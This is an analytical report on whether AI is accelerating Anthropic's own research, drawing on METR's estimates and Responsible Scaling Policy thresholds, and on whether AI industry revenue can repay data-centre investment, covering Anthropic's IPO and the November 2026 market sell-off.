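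Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and might help others go faster. The second reason is plausible if the causes are methods that a rival could copy, but it is less convincing as a reason to withhold the summary statistics that would let others test the 80% estimate.

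There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment here. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The result also went against the expectations of its staff, who had thought that diminishing returns and the dependence on compute made a marked acceleration unlikely.

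### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to double overall progress, AI must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

Capability depends on effective compute, which grows through both more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each supplies half of the growth. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast for total growth to double, because the algorithms' contribution must rise from half of the old total to one and a half times it. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

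Researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms. If compute for experiments is equally important, making algorithmic progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra roughly estimates that this speedup would take ten times as much labour today.

This is close to what Anthropic's employees say. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, the average estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that.

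The agreement only weakly supports either number. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. Cotra's figure also depends on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. Tripling algorithmic progress would take about 5 times the labour if labour had two-thirds of the weight, and 27 times if it had one-third.

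People may misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group studied, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated their gains from AI.

Kwa's 2.75-fold speed-up gives a much lower result. Under Cotra's simpler assumptions, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, it would make algorithmic progress 1.66 times as fast and overall progress 1.33 times as fast. That is close to the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If METR's estimate is right, either AI became far more useful to researchers after the second quarter or Kwa's figure was too low.

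If METR is right that the doubling happened and that AI caused it, Cotra's argument implies that Anthropic's researchers now work ten times as fast. Anyone who doubts that they do therefore has a reason to doubt that AI caused the doubling.

Cotra also says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR's finding doesn't establish that it will compound, because AI can double the pace of research even when λ is below β. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

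### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, the threshold requires overall progress to be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

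In September, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. In early November, it said in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

Part of this disagreement could come from how strictly people read the second condition. If progress is twice as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast. This case falls short of a twofold acceleration attributable to AI, but it meets a condition that requires only a doubling in which AI is a plausible main cause.

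The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic progressed faster for a time before that period, METR's method would give a higher ratio than Anthropic's. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

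The estimates also cover different models. METR's November figure includes three unreleased models (Models 2, 3 and 4 in its report). Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October. The document published with Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, compared with METR's 1.9. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models, but the difference is well within METR's confidence interval.

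In September, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) looked at the narrower question of whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing it. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. It was not trying to verify whether Anthropic had met any threshold in its policy, so we can't tell from its summary whether Anthropic's September finding was right. According to Mowshowitz, the system card that Anthropic published with the model gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. That is compatible with the November figure of "about 2", even if nothing changed in between.

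These differences are enough to explain why Anthropic and Cotra disagree, even if neither misread the data. The definition seems to matter most, because whether METR's central estimate is above or below the threshold depends on how one counts AI's share.

According to KSL, METR nevertheless said that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration in AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

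Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, had weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed it and criticised a small employee survey in which the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also said that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

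### Signs that the loop is still weak

People still direct the research at Anthropic. Its staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The model in which R grows in proportion to A assumes that AI can do every necessary part of the research, so it does not yet describe Anthropic well.

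Anthropic tries to track this with an automation index. In September, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

The rise was very steep, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index also doesn't convert directly into speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Doubling the speed of research would require large gains on the work that people still lead.

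The remaining work may also be the hardest to automate. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported on AI agents that researched unpublished questions from human researchers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they fit METR's finding that models are much worse at judgment than at tasks a computer can check.

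In September, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loop of AI speeding up its own development was not yet self-sustaining. METR's later estimate of a twofold speedup is compatible with that finding, because such a speedup can depend on the laboratory continuing to add people and chips.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for much of the acceleration, according to Naam, although their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed. Their finding is hard to reconcile with an 80% share for AI. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as the cause, so Anthropic could still have spent more on experiments, staff or training data. METR saw figures on some of these inputs, but outsiders can't read its reasons for giving them little weight.

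In OpenAI's data on real tasks, its agents' 80% time horizon was still only minutes long in October, which suggests that AI could not yet take over most of a research project. But AI can speed up research long before it is that reliable, if researchers can check its work quickly.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the laboratories, which choose what to measure and what to publish. Anthropic has an incentive to play up rapid progress, which may attract investors before its share sale, and an incentive to play it down, because it may also invite regulation. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that says its AI may soon double the pace of its progress, and wants it to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the threshold.

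## Can revenue repay the investment?

Investors in chips and data centres can ultimately recover their money only from people and companies that pay to use AI. The AI industry's revenue is an unreliable measure of how much these customers pay, because AI companies also buy a great deal from one another.

### Who pays whom

A company that uses Claude to write software pays Anthropic, directly or through a cloud provider such as Amazon. Anthropic rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those providers buy chips, mostly from Nvidia, which pays TSMC to make them. The Week's *The AI bubble* puts Nvidia's profit last year at over $120 billion. The companies that bought the chips still have to earn their money back over the next several years.

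AI laboratories pay cloud providers, which pay chipmakers, so adding their revenues together counts the same money more than once. If a customer pays a laboratory $10, the laboratory pays a cloud provider $6, and the provider pays a chipmaker $4, the three companies report $20 of revenue in total, although the customer spent only $10.

Some of the money also circulates within the industry. Nvidia has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic. Both rent computing capacity from cloud providers, which buy Nvidia's chips. The Week reports that the Bank for International Settlements found that more than half of the money invested in AI companies between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI companies. If Nvidia put $10 billion into a laboratory that spent all of it on computing, a cloud provider would report $10 billion of revenue before any outside customer had paid anything. The laboratory might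 well earn the money later, but until then the provider's growth is poor evidence of demand.

*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) explains that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through marketplaces run by Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, where other businesses can buy access to Claude. The Week says that Anthropic relies on the three companies for almost half of its revenue, which can overstate its dependence on them because many of the sales are to other businesses. Microsoft is also a customer, since its Copilot assistant uses Anthropic's models.

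The marketplaces also make it harder to compare laboratories' revenue. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20, a laboratory can report either $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, or just $80 of revenue. Its profit is the same either way. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that Anthropic uses the first method and some rivals the second, which makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison.

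### What the hyperscalers are spending

The four largest data-centre operators spent $207 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. The quarterly figures below are from the Financial Times, as reported by Finance.ua.

| Company | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Planned capex, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8bn | −$33.5bn | $220bn |
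| Alphabet | Over $50bn | −$9.1bn | $195bn–$205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | $18.6bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $35bn | −$2.1bn | About $150bn |

Meta had not had a quarter of negative free cash flow since going public in 2012. LaC News24 gives the estimate for Meta. Microsoft was the only one of the four with cash left over, and it had just cut its plan for the year from $175 billion, according to Parkiet's *Wyniki Amazona poniżej prognoz. Koncern nie zamierza jednak zaciskać pasa*. SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centres, plans to invest $88.1 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027.

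Newspapers also reported free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for Amazon, a figure that covers the past twelve months, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Over that period, Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion, and it spent $210.7 billion on property and equipment, according to 熊, in *亞馬遜AI資本開支年飆82%！ Q3自由現金流轉負 盤後曾瀉逾一成*. The existing business is producing more cash than ever to spend on data centres, but Amazon is spending more than the business produces.

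Any company that builds something large pays for it before the income starts, so negative cash flow doesn't show that the data centres are a bad investment. The hyperscalers used to pay for AI out of their profits from advertising, software and ordinary cloud services, and could wait for a return. But in 2026, capex at the four hyperscalers and Oracle should exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, according to the Brookings Institution paper *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). More of the money now comes from outside lenders and investors, who may be less patient.

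### Anthropic's accounts

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. The company reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier, and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Nolan describes the loss as one of the largest any company has recorded in a half-year.

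Most of that loss was a $72.4 billion accounting charge unrelated to selling AI. Anthropic had raised money with convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares the lenders would receive, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for the company. Anthropic paid no cash for this charge, although its earlier shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company.

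Anthropic's operating loss, the amount by which the cost of running the company exceeded revenue, was $693 million, or about 4% of revenue. The company prefers an adjusted figure, a profit of $1.6 billion, which excludes non-cash gifts to charity and the shares it pays to staff. Paying staff in shares is a cost to the other shareholders, so the operating loss seems the fairer figure. Operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash, compared with using $1.5 billion in the first half of 2025.

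A small loss is a better sign at Anthropic than it would be at a hyperscaler, because Anthropic rents its computing capacity and its expenses already include the cost of using the chips. The loss suggests that customers are paying nearly enough to cover that rent and the company's other expenses, including training new models. But the rent may still be too low for the owners of the chips to recover their investment.

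Anthropic's revenue growth slowed after June. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. Revenue had risen about 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the second. The adjusted operating margin also fell, from 19% to 11%. Mowshowitz blames several unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI, and expects that growth picked up again in the fourth quarter.

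When sales grow this fast, run rate is far higher than booked revenue. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum, yet the company booked only $16.3 billion in the whole half-year. Third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $67 billion a year. In August Reuters, citing one source, reported that the run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If so, monthly sales must have grown little, if at all, in August and September, which the 45% figure does not show.

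Some of Anthropic's revenue may be fragile. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic disclosed that many of its customers are AI start-ups that depend on venture capital, and they can pay only while investors keep funding them. Another 5% to 7% of revenue came from customers that Anthropic later found were breaking its rules.

### How much has Anthropic promised to spend?

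Published totals run from about $518 billion to more than $900 billion. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing capacity at roughly $800 billion. The Week's total of more than $900 billion is for projected spending on compute and infrastructure, so it may include money that Anthropic expects to spend but hasn't promised. The lowest total probably reflects a narrower count. A count of binding contracts at the end of June, for instance, would leave out later deals, optional capacity and perhaps leases on unfinished data centres.

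Even the lowest total is nearly eight times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. That would cover about a sixth of $800 billion, and customers or new investors would have to supply the rest. If the $800 billion were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $80 billion a year for computing alone, which is more than its present revenue.

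Anthropic roughly breaks even at its current size, but it has committed to paying for enough computing capacity for a business several times larger. Cloud providers expect those payments as part of their future revenue. If Anthropic's sales fell short, it would pay for capacity it didn't need, or the providers would lose some of that revenue.

### OpenAI's revenue and losses

Outsiders know less about OpenAI's finances. In September 2026, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, another kind of run rate, was close to $70 billion. A report in mid-August had put it above $40 billion. Both could be right, but that would mean growth of up to 75% in under seven weeks, which would need better evidence than these reports. CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* gives an estimate of about $100 billion for the combined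 annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, well below the $137 billion total from the latest figures.

In the best-known estimate of OpenAI's losses, from December 2025, Deutsche Bank economists compared forecast revenue of $345 billion between 2024 and 2029 with $488 billion of spending on data-centre computing. This leaves OpenAI $143 billion short, according to Commercial Observer's *Data Centers Continue to Vacuum Up the Investment Dollars* (2026). That figure is just computing spending minus revenue, so it excludes salaries and all other costs.

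The revenue forecast already looks cautious. At $70 billion a year, OpenAI would take in $210 billion from 2027 to 2029 without growing, and with moderate growth it would probably exceed the forecast. But a laboratory that grows faster than planned also needs more computing capacity, so higher revenue doesn't necessarily close the gap.

### What a one-gigawatt campus has to earn

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a data-centre campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. An investor who wants that money back with a return of r a year, in n equal yearly payments, needs each payment to be

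payment = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

With a 10% return and a five-year life, the fraction is 0.1 / (1 − 0.621), or 0.264. The campus would have to earn $10.8 billion a year on top of its running costs.

This calculation is too harsh because it assumes that the buildings wear out along with the chips. For a 200-megawatt campus, Van Nieuwerburgh puts the computing equipment at $5.6 billion, the building at $2.2 billion and the power supply at $0.4 billion. At the same cost per megawatt, a gigawatt campus would need $28 billion for equipment and $13 billion for buildings and power supply.

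The building lasts much longer than the equipment inside it. Goldman Sachs says estimates of an AI chip's useful life usually fall between four and six years, because chips break down and fall behind newer ones. A reasonable guess for the rest of the campus is 20 years. Meta's leases at Hyperion, a campus of about two gigawatts in Louisiana that the Brookings paper uses as its example, can run from 2029 to 2049.

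The building and power supply then need to earn $1.5 billion a year to return 10%, and the total depends mainly on how long the chips last.

At the paper's figure of 1,170 racks for every 200 megawatts, with 72 chips in each rack, the campus would hold about 421,000 chips. Dividing the yearly total by the number of chips and the hours in a year gives what each chip has to earn per hour.

| Life of the chips | Needed per year | Per chip-hour, always in use | Per chip-hour, in use 60% of the time |
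|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $10.4bn | $2.81 | $4.68 |
| 5 years | $8.9bn | $2.42 | $4.03 |
| 6 years | $8.0bn | $2.16 | $3.59 |

Electricity adds comparatively little to the cost. Drawing a gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $0.6 billion at $70 per megawatt-hour. Idle chips are a much bigger problem, because the owner has to recover their cost from fewer hours of use.

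The same arithmetic gives a rough test of Amazon, which spent about $116 billion on property and equipment in the year to September 2025. If all of it had gone into campuses like this one, with chips that last five years, Amazon would have to earn about $25 billion a year to repay it. A year later, revenue at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, was running $52 billion a year higher. That increase is about twice the annual capital cost, though running costs take some of it.

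The latest year's $211 billion is harder to repay, since that would take about $46 billion a year after running costs. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicts that AWS will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out*. Growth of 40% from today's run rate of $184 billion would add $74 billion a year, which would be enough if running costs took less than about 38% of it. Some of Amazon's spending goes on warehouses, so AWS doesn't have to repay all of it. But part of AWS's growth comes from laboratories such as Anthropic, whose payments depend on their own customers.

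### Where the $3.5 trillion comes from

Van Nieuwerburgh expects American companies to complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. At $41 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $7.5 trillion. His total of $10.3 trillion for 2025 to 2032 also includes early spending on another 118 gigawatts that would open later. That total averages 3.6% of American GDP a year, a larger share than any earlier infrastructure boom he examined.

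The Week reports that AI firms would need $3.5 trillion of revenue a year by 2032 to justify the spending. This figure probably comes from the same paper as the magazine's investment total. CNA quotes Van Nieuwerburgh as saying that they would need about $3.7 trillion, with revenue growing roughly 80% a year from about $100 billion. Six years of growth at exactly 80% would give $3.4 trillion, so the figures may differ because of rounding.

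The requirement of $3.7 trillion is about $20 billion for each of the 183 gigawatts, more than twice the $8.9 billion that the campus needs to repay its builders. The rest would have to pay for electricity, maintenance, the laboratories' staff and profit for every company involved. That is plausible, but the requirement then depends on much more than the cost of the buildings and chips.

The $100 billion starting point also makes the task look harder than it is, because it covers only OpenAI and Anthropic and leaves out what Google, Microsoft and Meta earn from AI in their own products. Starting from $200 billion, revenue would need to grow by 63% a year. The Week compares the $3.5 trillion with 9% of American GDP, although the laboratories sell worldwide.

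Companies may also build less than they have announced. Parkiet mentions a Columbia lecturer's model in which up to 45% of American AI infrastructure projects might never be built. If investment and the required revenue both fell by 45%, the industry would need about $2 trillion a year.

Gartner, a research firm, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and $6 trillion more by 2030. To recover this spending and earn a 12% return, data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026). Gartner forecasts at most $3.6 trillion, and expects companies that own significant infrastructure to earn less than half of that revenue.

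A 2030 deadline is strict, because a server bought that year will have had only a few months to earn anything. Gartner partly allows for this. It thinks that if spending continues as planned, the owners could reach a 12% return at the end of 2032 at the earliest, by which time more than $4 trillion of assets would be at risk of write-downs.

In November 2025, JPMorgan estimated that investors needed about $650 billion a year in revenue, indefinitely, for a 10% return on the investment it expected through 2030. Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend* converts this to $34.72 a month from every iPhone user. If the latest run rates are right, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue is already about a fifth of that $650 billion. The required revenue has risen since November 2025, mainly because companies plan to build much more.

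### Who could pay that much?

*Does the Current AI Buildout Depend on an Automation Agenda?* (Kshirsagar, 2026) considers two sources of revenue that could repay the investment. AI could make the economy larger and AI companies could take a share of the growth, or AI could replace workers and the companies could collect part of the wages employers used to pay. The paper compares three Anthropic Institute scenarios for how much AI adds to American GDP in 2030.

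| Scenario | Added to GDP in 2030 | Share of that gain equal to $3.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | $540bn | 685% |
| Substantial | $2.8tn | 132% |
| Extreme | $10.9tn | 34% |

The comparison is rough, since the revenue target is for 2032 and some of the revenue would come from abroad. But growth alone could plausibly supply that revenue only in the extreme scenario. $3.7 trillion is also 23% of the roughly $16 trillion that American employers spend on labour each year.

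AI companies can also take revenue from other businesses. A firm might cancel an older software subscription to pay for Claude, which would help repay a data centre without raising GDP or cutting anyone's wages. This will probably matter a good deal over the next few years, but global spending on software isn't large enough to supply most of the $3.7 trillion.

The planned buildout therefore seems to require AI progress close to the fast trajectory to pay for itself, though a smaller buildout could do so with much less capable AI.

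### Falling prices and free models

AI can be very useful to customers and still earn its makers too little to repay their investment. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls at least ninefold a year. Suppose a laboratory earns $9 billion this year from customers who use its AI to sort insurance claims, and competition then forces it to cut its price ninefold. To earn $9 billion again next year, it would need customers to sort nine times as many claims, and there may not be that many.

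Laboratories avoid this by releasing better models that they can charge more for. This works only while the best model is noticeably better than the cheap ones. On Artificial Analysis's index in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Xiaomi said that its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which anyone can download and run, scored 46. That is a clear lead, but The Week points out that most customers don't need the most sophisticated AI. If progress slowed, the free models would presumably catch up, and laboratories would struggle to charge much more than the cost of running a model.

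Free models are less of a threat to data centre owners, because those models also need chips to run on, but newer chips could reduce what owners earn from old ones. Performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year. If the rent for an old chip fell to match, chips costing $28 billion would have to earn $13.1 billion in their first year to return 10% a year over five years, because they would earn only $2.7 billion in the fifth. If rents stayed level, the chips would need to earn $7.4 billion a year. A shortage of chips can keep rents high for a while, and probably does now, but more supply would lower them.

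Neoclouds are the most exposed to this because they have no search engine or online shop to support them. Gartner expects spending on the kind of computing they rent out to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, too slowly for most providers to recover their costs before their chips need replacing. It predicts that over 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030, which could mean bankruptcy or a sale to a larger company.

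Even Google can lose money on a service people like. According to Finance.ua, Google's managers acknowledged in October that its AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet bring in as much advertising revenue as ordinary search links. A person who gets an answer from Gemini may be better served but click on fewer ads.

### What customers get for their money

Businesses are adopting AI fairly quickly. The Week reports that 25% of American businesses used it in October 2026, up from 13% a year earlier. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports a slower rise, from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on a Census Bureau question whose wording stayed the same. That is about six percentage points a year, half the rate in The Week's figures, and changes in the survey's wording may explain some of the difference.

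In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion of revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. Companies may need more time, but that share would probably have risen at least slightly if the agents were quickly paying for themselves.

Programming brings in more of Anthropic's revenue than any other use, but the gains from AI coding can shrink before they reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. Developers may be writing code that nobody needs, or waiting for people to review it. A company might pay for AI that produces 30% more releases, but probably not if its customers don't use them.

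The Bank of England estimates that companies that adopted AI became only 0.5% more productive over three years. A 0.5% gain across the whole American economy in 2030 would be worth about $170 billion, and AI companies could collect only part of it. The gain would have to be about 11% to be worth $3.7 trillion. The estimate covers years when the models were much weaker than they are now, so it is weak evidence about the next three years.

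In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly for the same reasons earlier technologies did. People have to find good uses for it, and organisations then have to change their habits, rules and division of work. A hospital could buy a better diagnostic model in an afternoon, but it might spend years testing the model, retraining staff and settling who is responsible for mistakes.

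This view is compatible with AI becoming important, but it is bad news for anyone who owns chips today. Revenue that arrives ten years late is worth 39 cents on the dollar to an investor who needs a 10% annual return, and the chips will have worn out long before then. Much of the eventual profit could go to companies that buy their equipment later at lower prices.

The laboratories' growth is hard to reconcile with slow adoption, since Anthropic's first-half revenue rose nearly 14-fold in a year. But a few large customers, start-ups and programmers account for much of that growth, and they can change how they work more easily than a hospital can. It may take a while to learn whether other customers will adopt AI nearly as quickly.

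### Does low revenue mean low capability?

In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued that people mostly used slow adoption as an excuse for what the models couldn't do. In his view, an AI as capable as a human professional would be easier to hire than a person, because it could read all of a company's documents within minutes and the company could copy it freely. Employers pay knowledge workers tens of trillions of dollars a year. If laboratories earned only a tiny fraction of that, he thought, their models must be far less capable than those workers.

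Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $67 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Over a similar period, METR's time horizon for Anthropic's best model rose from 5 hours and 20 minutes to about a working week. Both increases are about 7.5-fold. The close match is partly luck, but it fits Patel's view that limited capability had been holding revenue back. If slow-moving organisations had been the main obstacle, better models shouldn't have raised sales so much within a few months.

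His conclusion about the level of capability also still seems right. Even by the higher estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn less than 1% of what American employers spend on labour. This is consistent with the evidence from GDPx and OpenAI's agents that models can't yet do most professional work unsupervised.

However, revenue can understate capability. If several laboratories could replace an employee paid $100,000 a year with an agent that cost $2,000 a year to run, competition might push the agent's price close to $2,000. The laboratories would then collect about 2% of the old wage bill even if AI did all of the work. Patel's argument works best when one company is well ahead or when chips are too scarce for its rivals to expand.

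Anthropic's sales seem to have stalled in August and September 2026, probably because some of its customers preferred OpenAI's models. The best models kept improving during those months, so this is an early example of revenue failing to grow with capability.

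## What did the market fall of November 2026 show?

In October 2026, doubts about whether AI revenue could repay the investment began to push share prices down. On 8 October, AI shares fell after a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Within a week, investors were also selling the bonds of CoreWeave, a large neocloud. The biggest falls came in November.

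### From the midterms to early December

Democrats won the midterm elections of 3 November, and the next day the Dow Jones index rose 3%. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% on 5 November, its largest one-day drop since April 2025. Shares in companies that supply data centres fell most. The chipmaker AMD lost 17.3%, Nvidia 9.3% and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, 7.5%. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2% to 4%.

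Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company had sold them at $83, and they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. The next day, the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.28%, erasing its gains for the year. AFP calculated in The Standard (2026) that seven large technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion of market value in six weeks.

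The following week, Anthropic's shares briefly fell below $83. They had recovered to $110.76 by 1 December (The Business Times, *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies*, 2026), when Nvidia was still 34% below its October record. On 4 December, more bad news about OpenAI's revenue set off another fall.

Stanciuc puts the Nasdaq's close on 5 November at 11.9% below its October record, which implies a record of about 27,600. The other percentages in this table are calculated from that record.

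| Date | Nasdaq close | Below the October record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | 24,315 | 11.9% |
| 20 November | About 23,200 or lower | At least 16% |
| 1 December | 24,800 | 10.1% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 12.4% |

### How much did Anthropic raise?

Reports of the sum range from $81 billion to $119.5 billion because they count different shares. All the shares sold for $83.

| Sum | What it includes |
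|---|---|
| $81.3bn | The original 980 million shares |
| $93.5bn | The original shares and 147 million more that the banks had an option to buy |
| $91.6bn | Anthropic's part of the $93.5bn; existing shareholders received the rest |
| $107.3bn | The original shares and a private sale of $26bn to seven technology companies |
| $119.5bn | The original shares, the banks' extra shares and the private sale |

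Banks that run a share sale usually get an option to sell extra shares. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) explains that Anthropic's banks used theirs in full, which raised the total after the first reports. Based on figures Anthropic (2026) published on 20 November, the company itself received about $117.6 billion before fees.

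Anthropic's filing also lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). The highest of the published totals for its commitments was therefore correct. About $70.7 billion falls due within a year of 30 September. The share sale comfortably covers that amount but only 13% of the total.

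### What made investors sell?

Doubts about returns explain more of the fall than anything else. Investors sold shares in companies that had just reported good results, apparently because they doubted that those companies' customers could keep spending. The server maker HPE fell 16.3% on 24 November after raising its revenue outlook, and Dell fell 7.2% in early trading the next day after raising its forecasts for the third time this year, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. Nvidia also fell after its earnings beat expectations.

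Investors had a concrete reason to sell. OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion of annualized revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The September report of nearly $70 billion was therefore either too high or based on a broader measure. OpenAI responded that its annualized revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Both reports could be true if its consumer revenue shrank.

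A standard formula shows why prices can fall so far while earnings grow. If a company's cash flow grows at a constant rate g and investors want a return of r, then

value = next year's cash flow / (r − g)

With r at 9% and g at 5%, the company is worth 25 times next year's cash flow. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4%, it is worth 20 times, so the price drops by a fifth even though the company's earnings have not changed. In practice, growth slows over time, which makes prices somewhat less sensitive to the forecast.

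Higher interest rates raise r. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.84% on 5 November to 5.08% on 2 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), as traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates. In the formula, raising r by 0.24 percentage points lowers the price by about 6%, which could account for a modest part of Nvidia's 34% fall. But rates can't explain the falls of 5 November or 4 December, because yields fell on both days.

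Data-centre politics is a plausible explanation for the fall, but it is hard to test. Voters backed local limits on data centres, and Goldman Sachs estimated that moratoriums could affect 45% of planned American capacity. Fewer data centres would mean fewer chip sales, which fits the pattern of losses on 5 November. However, investors already knew who had won on 4 November, when the Dow had its best day after a midterm since 1982. Limits on building should also make existing data centres more valuable, yet CoreWeave fell 9.8%, perhaps because investors cared more about its need to keep expanding.

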